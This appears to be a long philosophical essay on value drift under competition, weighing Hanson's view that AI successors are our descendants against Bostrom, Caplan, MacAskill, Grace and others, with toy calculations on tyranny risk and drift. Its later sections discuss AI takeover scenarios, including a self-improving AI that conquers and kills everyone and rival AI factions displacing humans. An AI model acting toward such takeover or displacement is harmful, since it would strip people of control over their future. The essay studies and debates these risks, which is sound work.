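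Caplan's argument weakens the hope, which people might take from Hanson's, that a world tyranny would decay until it collapsed. Bad governments often fall because someone else is stronger, as Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. A world tyranny would have no foreign rivals, so it could become poor, stupid and badly run and still be stronger than anyone it ruled.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that a world government would worsen voters' ignorance, which is already a problem in national politics. MacAskill warns that people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be cruel or to lack a conscience. A dictator would also face little pressure to listen to moral criticism.

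Hanson thinks those who want to protect values from competition underestimate the danger of a power strong enough to do so. MacAskill proposed that humanity keep its options open while it thinks carefully about what is good, perhaps for centuries. He accepted that this would mean locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in, and called this the "lock-in paradox". Hanson replied that any power strong enough to limit competition among nations could also impose its own values on them. He guessed that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition.

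### Whether a minimal singleton avoids both dangers

Bostrom answers that a singleton can be minimal, enforcing a few basic rules and leaving most of life alone. In his 2004 paper, he says it could allow novelty and experiment because it could still intervene later if something threatened its constitution. It would have to restrain only agents that took over the space eudaemonic agents need. In his 2005 note, he adds that a singleton run by a superintelligent machine could deliberately increase the variety within it, even by artificial evolution.

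Allowing competition within a singleton is a good answer to much of the worry about rot. Countries already let badly run firms go bankrupt without letting anyone overthrow the state. A singleton could similarly let cities, companies and whole societies compete, and let people leave those that failed. It would lose only the competition that threatened its basic rules.

The body that enforces those rules would still have no rival to take over the work of its courts or software if they slowly got worse. Bostrom could say that a simpler body has less that can decay, but this body's job would not be simple. To tax minds that outsource their thinking, for example, it would have to know how billions of minds work and keep up as they redesigned themselves. The more experiments it allowed, the harder it would be to notice in time that one of them had become dangerous.

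Minimal government is a weaker answer to Caplan. A singleton that rarely uses force must still be able to defeat anyone who defies it, and ambitious people who captured it would have that power immediately. If the chance of someone turning it into a permanent tyranny were 1% per century, the chance of avoiding this for 10,000 years would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The singleton could reduce the danger by making itself very hard to capture. It might put enforcement in the hands of a machine that no ruler could reprogram. But reformers couldn't reprogram it either, so any mistake in its original rules would be permanent. If there were a procedure for reformers to correct it, tyrants might find a way to use the same procedure. Constitutions balance these risks by making amendments difficult but possible. They also rely on citizens who can resist a tyrant and foreign countries that can help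 them, and a singleton would have removed at least the foreign help.

Bostrom answers Hanson's objection better than he answers Caplan's. A well-designed minimal singleton could probably avoid stagnation for a long time, but no design he describes would make its power safe if the wrong people controlled it.

### Acting when prevention is risky

If prevention is possible but could lead to tyranny, the case for it depends on comparing two risks. Let *q* be the chance that competition ruins the future if nobody creates a world authority, and *r* the chance that such an authority becomes a permanent tyranny. Give a good future a value of 1, a ruined one a value of zero, and tyranny a value of −*t*. If the authority otherwise works perfectly, creating it is better only when

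r(1 + t) < q

Suppose half of the evolutionary futures in the 21% example would be ruinous, so that *q* is about 10%. If tyranny would be merely worthless, the authority is a good bet as long as its chance of becoming tyrannical is below 10%. If tyranny would be as bad as a good future would be good, that chance has to be below 5%. If competition would also destroy only half of the future's value, the chance has to be below 2.5%. Nobody knows any of these numbers well, but putting the risk of permanent tyranny that low would require great confidence in an untried form of government.

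A world without a singleton can usually still create one later, whereas a bad singleton may be impossible to remove, which favours waiting. But Assadi points out that competition can change what the competitors want. If people wait too long, any future that the powerful agents choose together will already reflect those changes.

Assadi suggests that coordination among many powers, a less drastic option than a world government, may be more promising. Countries could agree to limit a particular practice for 50 years, inspect one another, and then decide whether to renew the agreement. Such a treaty would give selection less time to operate without giving anyone permanent control. But it would be easier to break, and Bostrom's objection would apply to any country that stayed outside, since more competitive powers would overtake the rest.

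Better defences would let societies keep their values without obeying a common authority. But they would also protect cruel societies, and MacAskill notes that they could make the first division of territory last indefinitely, because whoever reaches a star first may be able to keep it.

Waiting for more evidence could therefore be a mistake in the case of space settlement. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small probes to every star in the galaxy and to galaxies beyond it. Once such probes have left at close to the speed of light, nobody can catch them. An agreement not to launch them until most countries had settled who could claim what would take far less power to enforce than an agreement about how every mind may develop. It would not stop selection on Earth, but it would keep a small group from deciding the values of distant galaxies before anyone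 else had a say.

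## By whose standard changed values count as a loss

Delaying the launch of probes would give more people a say in what distant galaxies will contain, but they would still need a way to decide which outcomes are worse. Even people who share a forecast can disagree about this. Caplan asked Hanson to score several futures, and Econlib (2016), an economics website, published the answers. On a scale from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best), Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never build any AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to a future that gets as far as emulations, and so has a decent chance of lasting longer. He would take off only a tenth of a point if biological humans died out a year after emulations arrived.

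Caplan didn't expect robots to wipe out humanity, but he said that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and even an infinite number of emulations wouldn't make up for it. Hanson answered that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm when the total value of the future is huge. He also accused Caplan of thinking that only minds made of certain atoms can matter. They were imagining the same events, so a better forecast would not have settled their argument.

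### Four standards

The simplest standard is what people value now. Samuel Scheffler's work gives it some support. As Nebel (2021) explains in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Scheffler holds that valuing something involves seeing reasons to cherish and preserve it, and that these reasons are real if the thing is worth valuing. People who love music therefore have reason to want it to last, without having to prove that nothing better could replace it. Bostrom starts from this standard when he asks whether strange new minds would be worthwhile "from our current point of view".

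But present values are less definite than they look. *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation with Katja in which Hanson imagines someone who likes a particular song. That person might not mind losing the song if people still listened to hip hop, or losing hip hop if people still had music. They might even accept the loss of music if people enjoyed something else that was complex, difficult and expressive. Hanson knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. Katja replies that people have reason to preserve whatever they do value, which is true but doesn't tell them how much change they could accept.

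Surveys may not help much either. In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues in which people judged possible futures for 2050. They cared most about how honest, caring and friendly future people would be, and very little about pleasure, wealth, poverty or freedom. Hanson suspects that people think about the distant future partly to show that they respect social norms. If so, their answers may not reveal what they would miss.

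One can instead judge how well descendants' lives go by the descendants' own standards. The philosopher L. W. Sumner defended such a standard in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He argued that a life goes well for someone who is satisfied with it, if that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Hanson often relies on a similar but simpler standard. He ends his summary of the emulation economy in the introduction to *The Age of Em* with the sentence "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

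Other philosophers appeal to what is good whether or not anyone thinks so. G. E. Moore held this view in *Principia Ethica* (1903), and it implies that everybody could be wrong about value. David Lewis proposed a less demanding view in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), where something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which mostly means imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. The two views can differ because creatures unlike us might imagine everything just as vividly and still value other things. Bostrom cites Lewis in a note on how minds could guard their preferences while altering themselves, and he asks what we would favour "upon reflection". He doesn't say whether reflection would discover what is good or help to determine it.

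The remaining standard is loyalty to descendants because they are ours. Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Hanson makes a more biological appeal in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, "even those who differ greatly from you", so he calls it a "huge evolutionary mistake" to fight them because they are strange.

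People can be loyal to their kin without being content with whatever happens to them. Hanson reassures readers of *The Age of Em* that wages near subsistence have been normal for most of history. In a second Econlib post (2016), Caplan asks whether a middle-class American parent would feel better on hearing this about their own child. Most parents want their children to live well and also to have children of their own. Burke's partnership includes the dead, so it gives heirs some duty to respect what their ancestors cared about.

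### Four cases

These standards can give different answers about the change from foraging to farming. A forager who valued equality, free time and a varied diet would see farming as a loss. For someone who judges by how well the farmers' lives go, the answer depends partly on whether a larger number of worse lives can be an improvement. Suppose a forager's life is worth 10 points to the person living it and a farmer's is worth 4. If the same land feeds 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, farming lowers the average from 10 to 4 but raises the total from 1,000 to 4,000.

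Foragers who judged the change by kinship would not all reach the same answer either. One who took up farming might have had many more descendants and could be pleased about that. But where incoming farmers displaced the foragers, most of the later population was not descended from them, so Hanson's advice to favour one's descendants would have given them a reason to resist.

A devout Catholic from 1500 would be impressed by modern food and medicine but would dislike much else about the modern world. Believing that unbelievers suffer forever in hell, they would think the decline of faith far worse than any disease. This objection depends on a belief as well as a value. If there is no hell, someone who learned this might keep the same concern for others and come to approve of much that had seemed terrible. Other objections, such as to children defying their parents, might remain no matter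 what the person learned. Judging by our own values, most of us are glad to have been born in our own time. If the standard is kinship, all that matters is that we are descended from people like that Catholic.

Bostrom also describes a world of workers who do nothing except their jobs. Most people today would see a loss, and Bostrom calls such a world "radically impoverished" even though its inhabitants are conscious. But if the workers love their work, they have little to complain about. The same goes for anyone who thinks happiness is the only thing good in itself. People who reflected on their values would condemn this future only if they concluded that friendship or play matters beyond the pleasure it brings.

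Sumner requires that satisfaction be autonomous. If these workers fail that requirement because competition selected them for contentment, then much of our own satisfaction fails it too, because selection also gave us our fondness for food, company and children. The case against their satisfaction is stronger if an employer designed or chose them to be content for the employer's own profit, because someone else then arranged their approval in advance.

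The last case is a rich economy with no conscious being in it. Almost nobody today would want this. There would be no lives that could go well by anyone's standard, and no one left to reflect. Moore is a partial exception. He asked readers to imagine a beautiful world and an ugly one that nobody could ever see, and he judged it better for the beautiful one to exist. But later in the same book, he said that beauty by itself has negligible value compared with awareness of it.

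Even this future could be acceptable by the standard of kinship if unconscious machines counted as descendants. They might count under Hanson's broad definition, since a machine could carry on many of our habits without feeling anything. Hanson doesn't draw that conclusion, because he expects future AIs to have real experiences. He also suggested to Katja that the problem might be cheap to solve, since customers would pay perhaps 5% more for a conscious cook or driver. Katja thought they might prefer an unconscious one. If unconscious workers were 10% cheaper, a 5% premium would not be enough to preserve consciousness.

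| Standard | Forager judging farmers | Person of 1500 judging us | Content workers with no leisure | Rich economy with nobody conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the earlier people value | Loss | Largely a loss | Loss | Loss |
| How later lives go by their own lights | Depends on whether numbers count | Gain | Little or no loss | Loss |
| What is good, or what reflection would favour | Disputed | Probably a gain | Loss, unless only happiness matters | Loss |
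| Loyalty to kin | Depends on who left descendants | No loss | No loss, if their lives are good | No loss only if unconscious machines count as kin |

Bostrom says it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, and Hanson told Caplan much the same. Hanson and Bostrom disagree mostly about the workers, whose lives Hanson would judge by whether the workers are glad to be alive.

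### Values that nobody chose

Hanson's main argument for accepting new values is that our own came from a process nobody controlled. In *The Age of Em*, he tells readers that they overrate moral progress as a cause of new attitudes, and that changes in people's circumstances matter more. The historian Ian Morris (2015) similarly argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that the way people get their energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and that values follow. Most people now favour democracy and equality between the sexes, whereas most people in the 10,000 years before the nineteenth century did not. If Morris is right, our belief in equality is largely a result of using coal and oil.

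Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate it with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In the parallel argument about values, the premises are that natural selection largely shaped our values and that it doesn't track what is truly good, and the conclusion is that our values are unjustified.

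Sharon Street made an influential version of this argument in 2006. She saw no reason to think that knowing the truth about what is good would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Parents who loved their children left more descendants whether or not such love was good, so the fact that nearly everyone loves their children is not evidence that they should.

Even if this argument works, it doesn't support accepting whatever values come next. The discovery about the pill leaves you with no opinion about baobabs, and gives you no reason to adopt the opinion of someone who took a different pill. If selection undermines our values, it undermines our descendants' values for the same reason. It also undermines the claim that we should be loyal to our descendants. Hanson defends that loyalty by pointing out that natural selection favours it, but debunking arguments treat that kind of origin as a reason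 for doubt.

It also matters whether a value is enough like a belief to be mistaken in this way. Suppose the pill had instead made you love baobab trees. When you found out, you might be annoyed and try to get over it, or decide you were glad to love them. Facts about where baobabs grow wouldn't show which response was right. Similarly, a father who learns why evolution made parents love their children has learned something about himself, but he hasn't found a mistake in his love for his daughter.

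Debunking arguments are therefore most damaging to the view, held by Moore, that goodness is independent of all attitudes. Street concluded that we should give up this view and defended a form of constructivism, on which moral facts depend on the attitudes of the people making moral judgements. Different courses of evolution would then produce different moral facts. Constructivism makes it easier to defend our values against debunking, but harder to criticise descendants whose attitudes have changed. The workers who care only about their jobs, for example, might be right by their own standards, just as we are by ours.

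Some debunking arguments apply only to certain values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine selfish values but not universal benevolence, since natural selection is unlikely to have favoured equal concern for strangers. If they are right, people should keep their impartial concern for everyone's welfare and be less attached to family, tribe and species. People would then have less reason to object to strange but happy descendants, but just as much reason to prevent a future in which everyone was miserable or nobody existed to benefit.

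The debunking argument weakens one kind of resistance. Someone who says our values deserve to rule the universe because they are correct needs to explain how we came to have the correct ones. But someone who wants friendship to continue because it is precious to them hasn't claimed that their values are correct, so it doesn't matter that their reasons may not persuade a stranger.

### Keeping what is already valuable

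In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) went further and defended a bias towards existing things of value, arguing that people can reasonably want to keep such things even when they could replace them with something better. Suppose a museum could destroy a fine statue to make a slightly finer one. Cohen thought that if the museum gladly did so, it would be treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty. People care about the statue itself, and they would be right to regret its loss.

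Cohen gave three grounds for this bias. A thing can matter as the particular thing it is, or because of its connection with someone's life. He also thought people should accept some things as given, without trying to shape them. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that the bias isn't absolute. A much better statue, or a hospital that needed the site, could outweigh it.

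If this applies to ways of life as well as statues, it helps Bostrom. People could want to keep love, jokes and music without having to show that a universe full of contented specialists would be worse overall. But Nebel's objections to Cohen's view are important here. Nobody has reason to preserve every sandcastle, and a person enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to prolong it if a better one is available. Cohen's view also gives an advantage to whatever exists at the time. His example of something worth preserving was All Souls College, Oxford. Nebel imagines that the college becomes a Christian rock label, hosts children's birthday parties, and then has the chance to change back. Cohen would surely have wanted to restore the college, yet his principle gives some reason to keep the record label if it has any value of its own.

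The same would be true of whole societies. Suppose a world with leisure is worth 110 and one without it is worth 100, and conservatives accept a replacement only if it is at least 20% better. Those who live with leisure will fight to keep it. If they fail, conservatives a century later will refuse to bring it back, because a world with leisure would be only 10% better than theirs. Under Cohen's principle, foragers should have stayed foragers, and we should keep the world that farming produced.

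Scheffler's view avoids some of these difficulties because it ties the reason for preserving something to the fact that people value it. We needn't preserve a sandcastle if part of what we value is that it won't last. But Scheffler also thinks we can value only what we are acquainted with. The awkward consequence is that later workers who had never known leisure would have no reason of this kind to regret its absence, so the loss would matter to us now but to nobody after we had gone.

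Nebel prefers to base conservatism on concern for things that can themselves fare well or badly. A person clearly can, but it is much less clear that a practice such as storytelling can, apart from the storytellers and their listeners. Nebel's view strongly supports protecting the people who already exist, as Caplan wanted, but it may do little to keep their great-grandchildren from turning out different.

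Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that the reason to conserve things is the pain of losing what one is attached to. This explains why rapid change can be cruel, for example when an old man can no longer follow the customs of his village. Slow change between generations might cause hardly any of this pain. Each person could keep their attachments until death while their children became attached to something slightly different, and after fifty generations nothing would be left of the original way of life. On Quigley's account, people have reason to slow change to a human pace but little reason to stop it.

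Cohen's defenders still have to show that they aren't just used to the way things are. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this in 2006, described on LessWrong's page on the *Reversal Test*. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity should ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they answer yes, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be about right. According to the page, people can often do so. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that preferring the present state can sometimes be fully rational.

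Bostrom's fears pass this test fairly easily. He thinks less consciousness and less play would be bad, but his argument doesn't imply that more of either would also be bad. The test is harder to pass for someone who wants to preserve today's exact balance between, say, personal freedom and duty to one's parents, because they would have to explain why the balance of 1500 and its opposite are both worse than the one they grew up with.

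### Whether our ancestors should have stopped us

If we are entitled to stop our descendants from becoming too different from us, it seems our ancestors were entitled to do the same to us. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. He thinks progress happened partly because they didn't. A Future of Life Institute review of *The Age of Em* gives the example of *Brave New World*, which Aldous Huxley meant as a "negative utopia". Many things in it, such as mass consumerism and a freer attitude to sex, are now commonplace, yet most people would choose life today over life in the 1930s.

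Hanson told Katja that any descendants might forget what their ancestors cared about, and that our own ancestors took this risk by letting us exist. He thought that reducing this risk for ourselves was neither feasible nor fair. We let children choose some of what they become, and he asked why later generations should not have the same freedom. He compared trying to control the future to trying, in 1960, to decide what all later computers could be like. Even if engineers had stopped to think for twenty years, they would have learned little, because people discover most things about computers by building them.

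One reply is to accept the comparison. Perhaps people in 1500 did have good reason, given their values, to prevent the modern world, and we have good reason to be glad that they failed. These views are consistent, just as two chess players can each want to win. But those who give this reply can't expect sympathy from their descendants. They are also making a narrower claim, that the future would be worse for people like themselves rather than worse in general.

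Talk of what "our ancestors" valued is also misleading, because they disagreed with each other. A slaveholder in 1500 would have voted against abolition, but a slave would have welcomed it without needing any new ideas. Many of the changes we are proudest of gave people what they already wanted but lacked the power to get. If the most powerful people of that time had frozen their society's values, they would have overruled other people alive then, as well as us.

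Defenders of resistance more often appeal to what people would endorse on reflection. In another of Hanson's conversations, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said he thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian brought to the present would be shocked at first, but would then see a great deal of good in it and, on reflection, endorse most of our attitudes, including our rejection of slavery. He said people worshipped Apollo largely for practical benefits, so a Greek who learned that worship brought none might stop without regret. On this view, our ancestors would have been mistaken to stop us even by their own deeper standards, but we might not be mistaken by ours to prevent a future without consciousness.

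Hanson answered by listing changes the ancients might never accept. We no longer honour their gods or family lines, we talk back to our elders, and we put romance ahead of duty to our families. He said that people mostly don't see their attitudes to marriage, nation and death as means to another end, so showing that an attitude is no longer useful won't necessarily change it. He also thought that changes in people's values have rarely come from argument.

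This last point weakens Mowshowitz's reply less than it seems to. The reply depends on whether people would endorse a change in values after careful thought, and they could endorse even a change that came about by accident. Abolition could pass this test even if economic interests did more than sermons to bring it about.

Deciding who should do the reflecting is harder. The workers who love their jobs will approve of the change that produced them, as slaves might if their owners could redesign their minds. So approval from people who have already changed is weak evidence. But people who haven't yet changed may reject something only because they can't imagine it. A change is easiest to defend when well-informed people on both sides of it would approve. The end of slavery plausibly comes close to meeting this standard, at least for those who could bear to imagine being slaves. The loss of all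 consciousness can't, because nobody would be left to approve of it afterward.

Reflection may also lead different people to different values. Assadi points out that if values depend on attitudes, there may be several equally good ways of idealising them, and people who start with different values may end with different ones even if they follow the same procedure. A Catholic and a Muslim of 1500 might each have reflected for a thousand years and still disagreed about our values.

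The most serious problem is practical, because Lewis's ideal conditions include imagining a change's results in full, and no forager could have imagined a hospital. A rule that permitted only changes people endorsed in advance might therefore have kept everyone foraging. The distinction between reflection and mere selection explains why some changes deserve to be called losses, but it is a poor guide to which unfamiliar changes to forbid. Its guidance is clearest for changes that would leave people unable to reconsider.

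### Whether values have improved

The argument from our ancestors also assumes that stopping past changes in values would have been a mistake because values have since improved. *Value evolution*, an online forum post, denies that anyone could have evidence of this improvement, since every society will find its own values best. The post also says that people adopt moral advances when doing so becomes economically advantageous for those in power.

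The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful about finding evidence. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), he imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 scales from −1 to +1. One culture might put racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. If values move at random, no position on a scale should be hard to leave, and trends in different cultures should point in different directions. If cultures slowly approach moral truth, those far from the right position should tend to move towards it, and those close to it should tend to stay. Researchers could test this by surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia, though Schwitzgebel admits such a survey would be hard to do well.

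A simple calculation shows what such a survey could establish. Suppose ten cultures change independently, and each is equally likely to move up or down on a given scale. The chance that all ten move the same way is

2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512

so even with 26 scales, one would expect no such agreement by chance. But cultures copy one another. If the ten belonged to two groups whose members always moved together, they would all agree on about half the scales by luck alone. The worldwide spread of liberal values in the last two centuries is therefore weaker evidence than a count of countries suggests.

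Even a clear trend in values might not be progress, because selection can also produce a trend. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas argues that two processes unrelated to moral truth can explain the spread of liberal values. First, many people adopt these values out of self-interest. Second, as societies grow richer, they suppress violence better and make it easier for people to feel empathy, which encourages liberalism. Cofnas thinks evolution debunks moral beliefs based on empathy, so the liberal shift in many cultures supports neither moral realism nor its denial.

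To tell progress from selection, researchers would need cases in which the two would lead to different outcomes. Britain's abolition of the slave trade may be one. In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher argued that the trade was still valuable to Britain when Parliament abolished it in 1807. If he was right, moral conviction led a powerful country to act against its economic interest, contrary to the forum post's claim. This suggests that moral argument sometimes changes what a country does, though one example can't show that this is common, and other historians have put more weight on economic motives.

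Assadi suggests that if there are moral facts that people can investigate much as they investigate physics, future people might come to agree about what is good, as they probably will about matter and energy. That would happen only if enough people wanted to find out what is good and were able to act on the answer. Assadi also notes that fitness and moral desirability are different properties, so it would be strange if they coincided perfectly.

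If Cofnas and Morris are right, the moral trends of the last two centuries depended on wealth, safety and cheap energy, so they could reverse among the much poorer descendants Hanson expects.

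## Whether AI successors would be a greater loss than changed humans

Hanson expects many of our descendants to be machines, and he doesn't think this makes the future much worse. Most people who worry about AI disagree. They might be sorry if their distant human descendants had strange values, but they would call a world that belonged to strange machines a catastrophe. For more than a decade, Hanson has been asking them to explain why they judge the two cases so differently.

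An online post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, reproduces an early version of his challenge. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned that machines more capable than people might destroy what people value without aiming to. Hanson repeated a passage of theirs, replacing the machines with "descendants," to show that the worry still made sense. He thought the worry followed from much older trends. Human power has grown at an increasing rate, and values have changed fastest when power grew fastest. People therefore see more change in a lifetime than their ancestors did, and are more likely to grow old among younger people who are more powerful and want different things.

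Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until someone knew how to give machines stable and desirable goals. Hanson called people with such aims "value totalitarians", since they would give up growth to control values, much as political totalitarians give it up to control politics. He doubted that the plan was feasible and distrusted the power it would require, but he admitted it was worth considering.

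### AIs as descendants

Hanson made the fullest case for treating AIs as family in his 2023 "mind children" essay for Quillette. People want AIs they can work and live with, so developers give them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and inquiry. When those AIs help build better AIs, they will tend to pass these traits on. Hanson counts culture among a person's "genes", so he concludes that AIs are literally our descendants.

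In a conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace, which *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases, Hanson compared training an AI to raising a child. Adults pressure children to act as if they share the adults' values, and eventually the children do share them. He expects this to work for AIs too, because an AI that behaves as if it has our values is a better product.

He also offers an analogy with space travel. Suppose someone wants to forbid people to leave Earth because space is so big that its inhabitants would eventually outnumber and dominate those who stayed. Once both groups exist, people on Earth might reasonably take their own side. But before anyone has left, all future space dwellers would be descendants of people on Earth, so keeping everyone at home only limits how many descendants they can have. Hanson thinks people who want to keep all minds biological are making the same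 mistake. He told Mowshowitz that biological humans are an "infertile faction", meaning a group that people can favour without helping their own genes or ideas to spread. A person's generation is another example, whereas a family is a fertile faction.

The analogy is incomplete because settlers on Mars would take their whole nature with them, whether or not anyone understood it, while a machine gets only what its makers manage to give it. Mowshowitz said that nobody knows how to give it our values. Hanson answered that our AIs will at least be more like us than AIs built by aliens would be. Mowshowitz wasn't sure even that would be true if the builders botched the job.

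The person who posted Hanson's 2012 reply made the related objection that we need some reason to think AIs resemble children in the ways that matter. One could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child", but nobody would conclude that we should treat it as one. Developers also have to choose which AIs to build. If they build one that is friendly to people, someone can accuse them of brainwashing it or of preventing an unfriendly one from existing, but the same accusation would apply if they built the unfriendly one.

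Hanson's own standard gives people a reason to be selective about their AI successors. Suppose one design would carry on 30% of what someone cares about and produce 1,000 successors, while another would carry on 90% but produce only 500 because it took longer to develop. The first passes on the equivalent of 300 full heirs and the second 450. Someone who wanted only to spread their own genes and ideas would choose the second and accept the delay. The kinship argument is therefore a good reason not to reject every possible artificial descendant, but it doesn't support haste or show that any particular AI is closely related to us.

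### A future that was never going to be aligned

Hanson's other argument, which doesn't depend on kinship, is that our descendants were never going to be "aligned" with us, even without AI. He made it in an April 2023 Overcoming Bias post about fear of the future, relying on three assumptions: human cultures can take almost any form, they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and the rate of technological and economic change will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

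If culture changed fifty times faster than it does now, someone with forty years left to live would see as much change as 2,000 years would bring at today's pace. The old would share the world with people as foreign to them as the ancient Romans are to us, and far more powerful. Hanson hoped the young would let the old retire on their investments, but he said this was far from assured.

He compared this future with the one that most worried his followers at the time, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He listed three differences. In the AI story, the descendants are products of metal and mathematics, the change comes much faster, and a single conqueror is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubted that the first difference mattered much and thought the second was implausible. One reader commented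 that the list left out a difference that seemed important, which is that all humans die in the AI story.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson asked why people are so willing to "other" AIs, or treat them as outsiders. He attributed this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which grows when people know little about what is coming.

Prejudice explains little about the people who worry most, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for an indefinite worldwide halt to AI research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in a 2024 essay on Hanson's accusation that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him generally care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind that the hardware is silicon. Carlsmith added that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, you have good reason to worry when he gains power,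 and calling him "other" doesn't make that worry a prejudice.

One of Carlsmith's readers thought he had missed part of the accusation, which is that people who fear AIs often imagine them acting together against humanity. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they never do, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might likewise split into factions, many of them including humans. That would make a coordinated takeover less likely, but it is less reassuring about slow competition, since people could lose their wealth and influence to many rival AIs as easily as to a united group.

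### What biology holds in place

Mowshowitz said he would be mostly content if people with the values of China in 2000 BC settled the whole galaxy. He didn't share those values, but he thought nearly all past human societies had something he could approve of, and he attributed this to the way biological humans work. He did not expect to feel the same about AIs. He said he would be confused and upset if his grandchildren turned out as different from him as he expected AIs to be.

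Garfinkel made the same point in reply to a reader who quoted Hanson's view that people concerned about value drift have no special reason to focus on AI. He thinks human biology very strongly biases people towards certain values, even if it sets no hard limits, and that an AI need not share this bias. He therefore considers AI a natural focus for anyone who fears that future agents will have very different and bad values.

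Even if human nature only biases values, it can greatly limit how far they drift in the long run. Suppose a society's values move one point on some scale each generation, in a random direction. If nothing pulls them back, they will typically be about 10 points from where they started after 100 generations and about 100 points away after 10,000. Now suppose that human nature pulls them back each generation by a tenth of their distance from the start. They will then typically stay within two or three points of it, however long the process lasts. If selection also pushes them in one direction by a point per generation, they settle 10 points away instead of moving off forever. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that cultures could vary as widely as anthropologists have found and still stay within a certain range.

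Hanson's best answer is that people may not keep their biology. Genetic engineering could change the desires that limit how far values drift, and emulations could edit their own minds. Someone who relied on human nature to preserve human values would have to restrict both technologies as well as AI. Descendants with ordinary brains would probably keep values closer to ours than AIs would, but we have less reason to expect this of descendants who redesign themselves every few years.

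Hanson concedes that AIs could in principle have any values, but he expects the first ones to resemble people because they will take over people's jobs and work alongside them. He told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that laughter, love, law and markets exist because they are useful, so some version of them should survive. People reply to him that they want the human version. Aaronson was somewhat sympathetic and said the golden rule seems almost as hard to vary as arithmetic.

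Grace worried about a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. Hanson replied that people don't understand their own motives well enough to judge an AI's. He said they can't tell whether they want profits so that others will like them, or want to be liked so that they can make profits. He asked whether she would be horrified to discover that a desire for status explained most of her behaviour.

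This is a reasonable warning against demanding pure motives from machines when we don't have them ourselves. But Grace's example was about whether anyone enjoys the result. A woman who learned that she had made friends for status would still have enjoyed their company, whereas a ledger enjoys nothing. Hanson is less worried about this than most people because he thinks experience is common. The writer Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* introduces an interview in which Hanson explains why he thinks Hanania's computer has subjective experiences. If he is right, a world of machines would contain experiences, though they might be ones that nobody would want.

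### Speed and force

Aaronson thought the main difference was the rate of change. People can accept each generation differing from the last by 1%, even though the small changes eventually add up to a very different world. He considered an abrupt takeover much worse, partly because those about to lose power have little chance to influence whoever replaces them. He compared gradual change to his own life. He has almost nothing in common with himself at age two, but he can trace a continuous line from that child to who he is now.

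Hanson replied that AI will change continuously too, with each version much like the one before. He argued that we should compare early AIs with people now and far-future AIs with far-future humans, and thought it unfair to compare the strangest far-future AIs with today's humans.

Some years earlier, Hanson had also questioned why it should matter how soon values change. Suppose AI would bring about a certain change in values in 30 years, while human culture would take 1,000 years to reach the same point. Someone who cares equally about all times will regret both changes equally, and someone who discounts the future by 50% a year will hardly care about either. But at a discount of 2% a year, the change in 30 years keeps about 55% of its weight, while the change in 1,000 years keeps less than a hundred-millionth. Hanson granted that people with such intermediate rates have a reason to fear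 AI more. But he thought altruists should discount by how much has happened rather than by how many years have passed, which would make the two changes equally bad.

That may be right about strangers in the far future, but it doesn't help people who would be alive when the change came. One reader pointed out that our distant descendants can't kill us, because we will have died long before they are born. Another compared Hanson's argument to telling a ten-year-old about to be hit by a car that she would have become a different person in twenty years anyway, which is true but no reason for her to stay in the car's path.

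Hanson replies that fast cultural change would bring human generations into conflict too. Anyone who thinks AIs are uniquely dangerous must believe that human descendants would be far less likely to kill their elders, even if their values had changed just as much. He asks how sure people are of that. Many could be fairly sure, because values have changed quickly over the past two centuries and the young have repeatedly become richer and better armed than the old, yet they have very rarely tried to exterminate their parents' generation. Affection for one's parents probably explains much of this. Children have that affection without anyone designing it, and an AI might not, so the danger of force is again partly a problem of biology.

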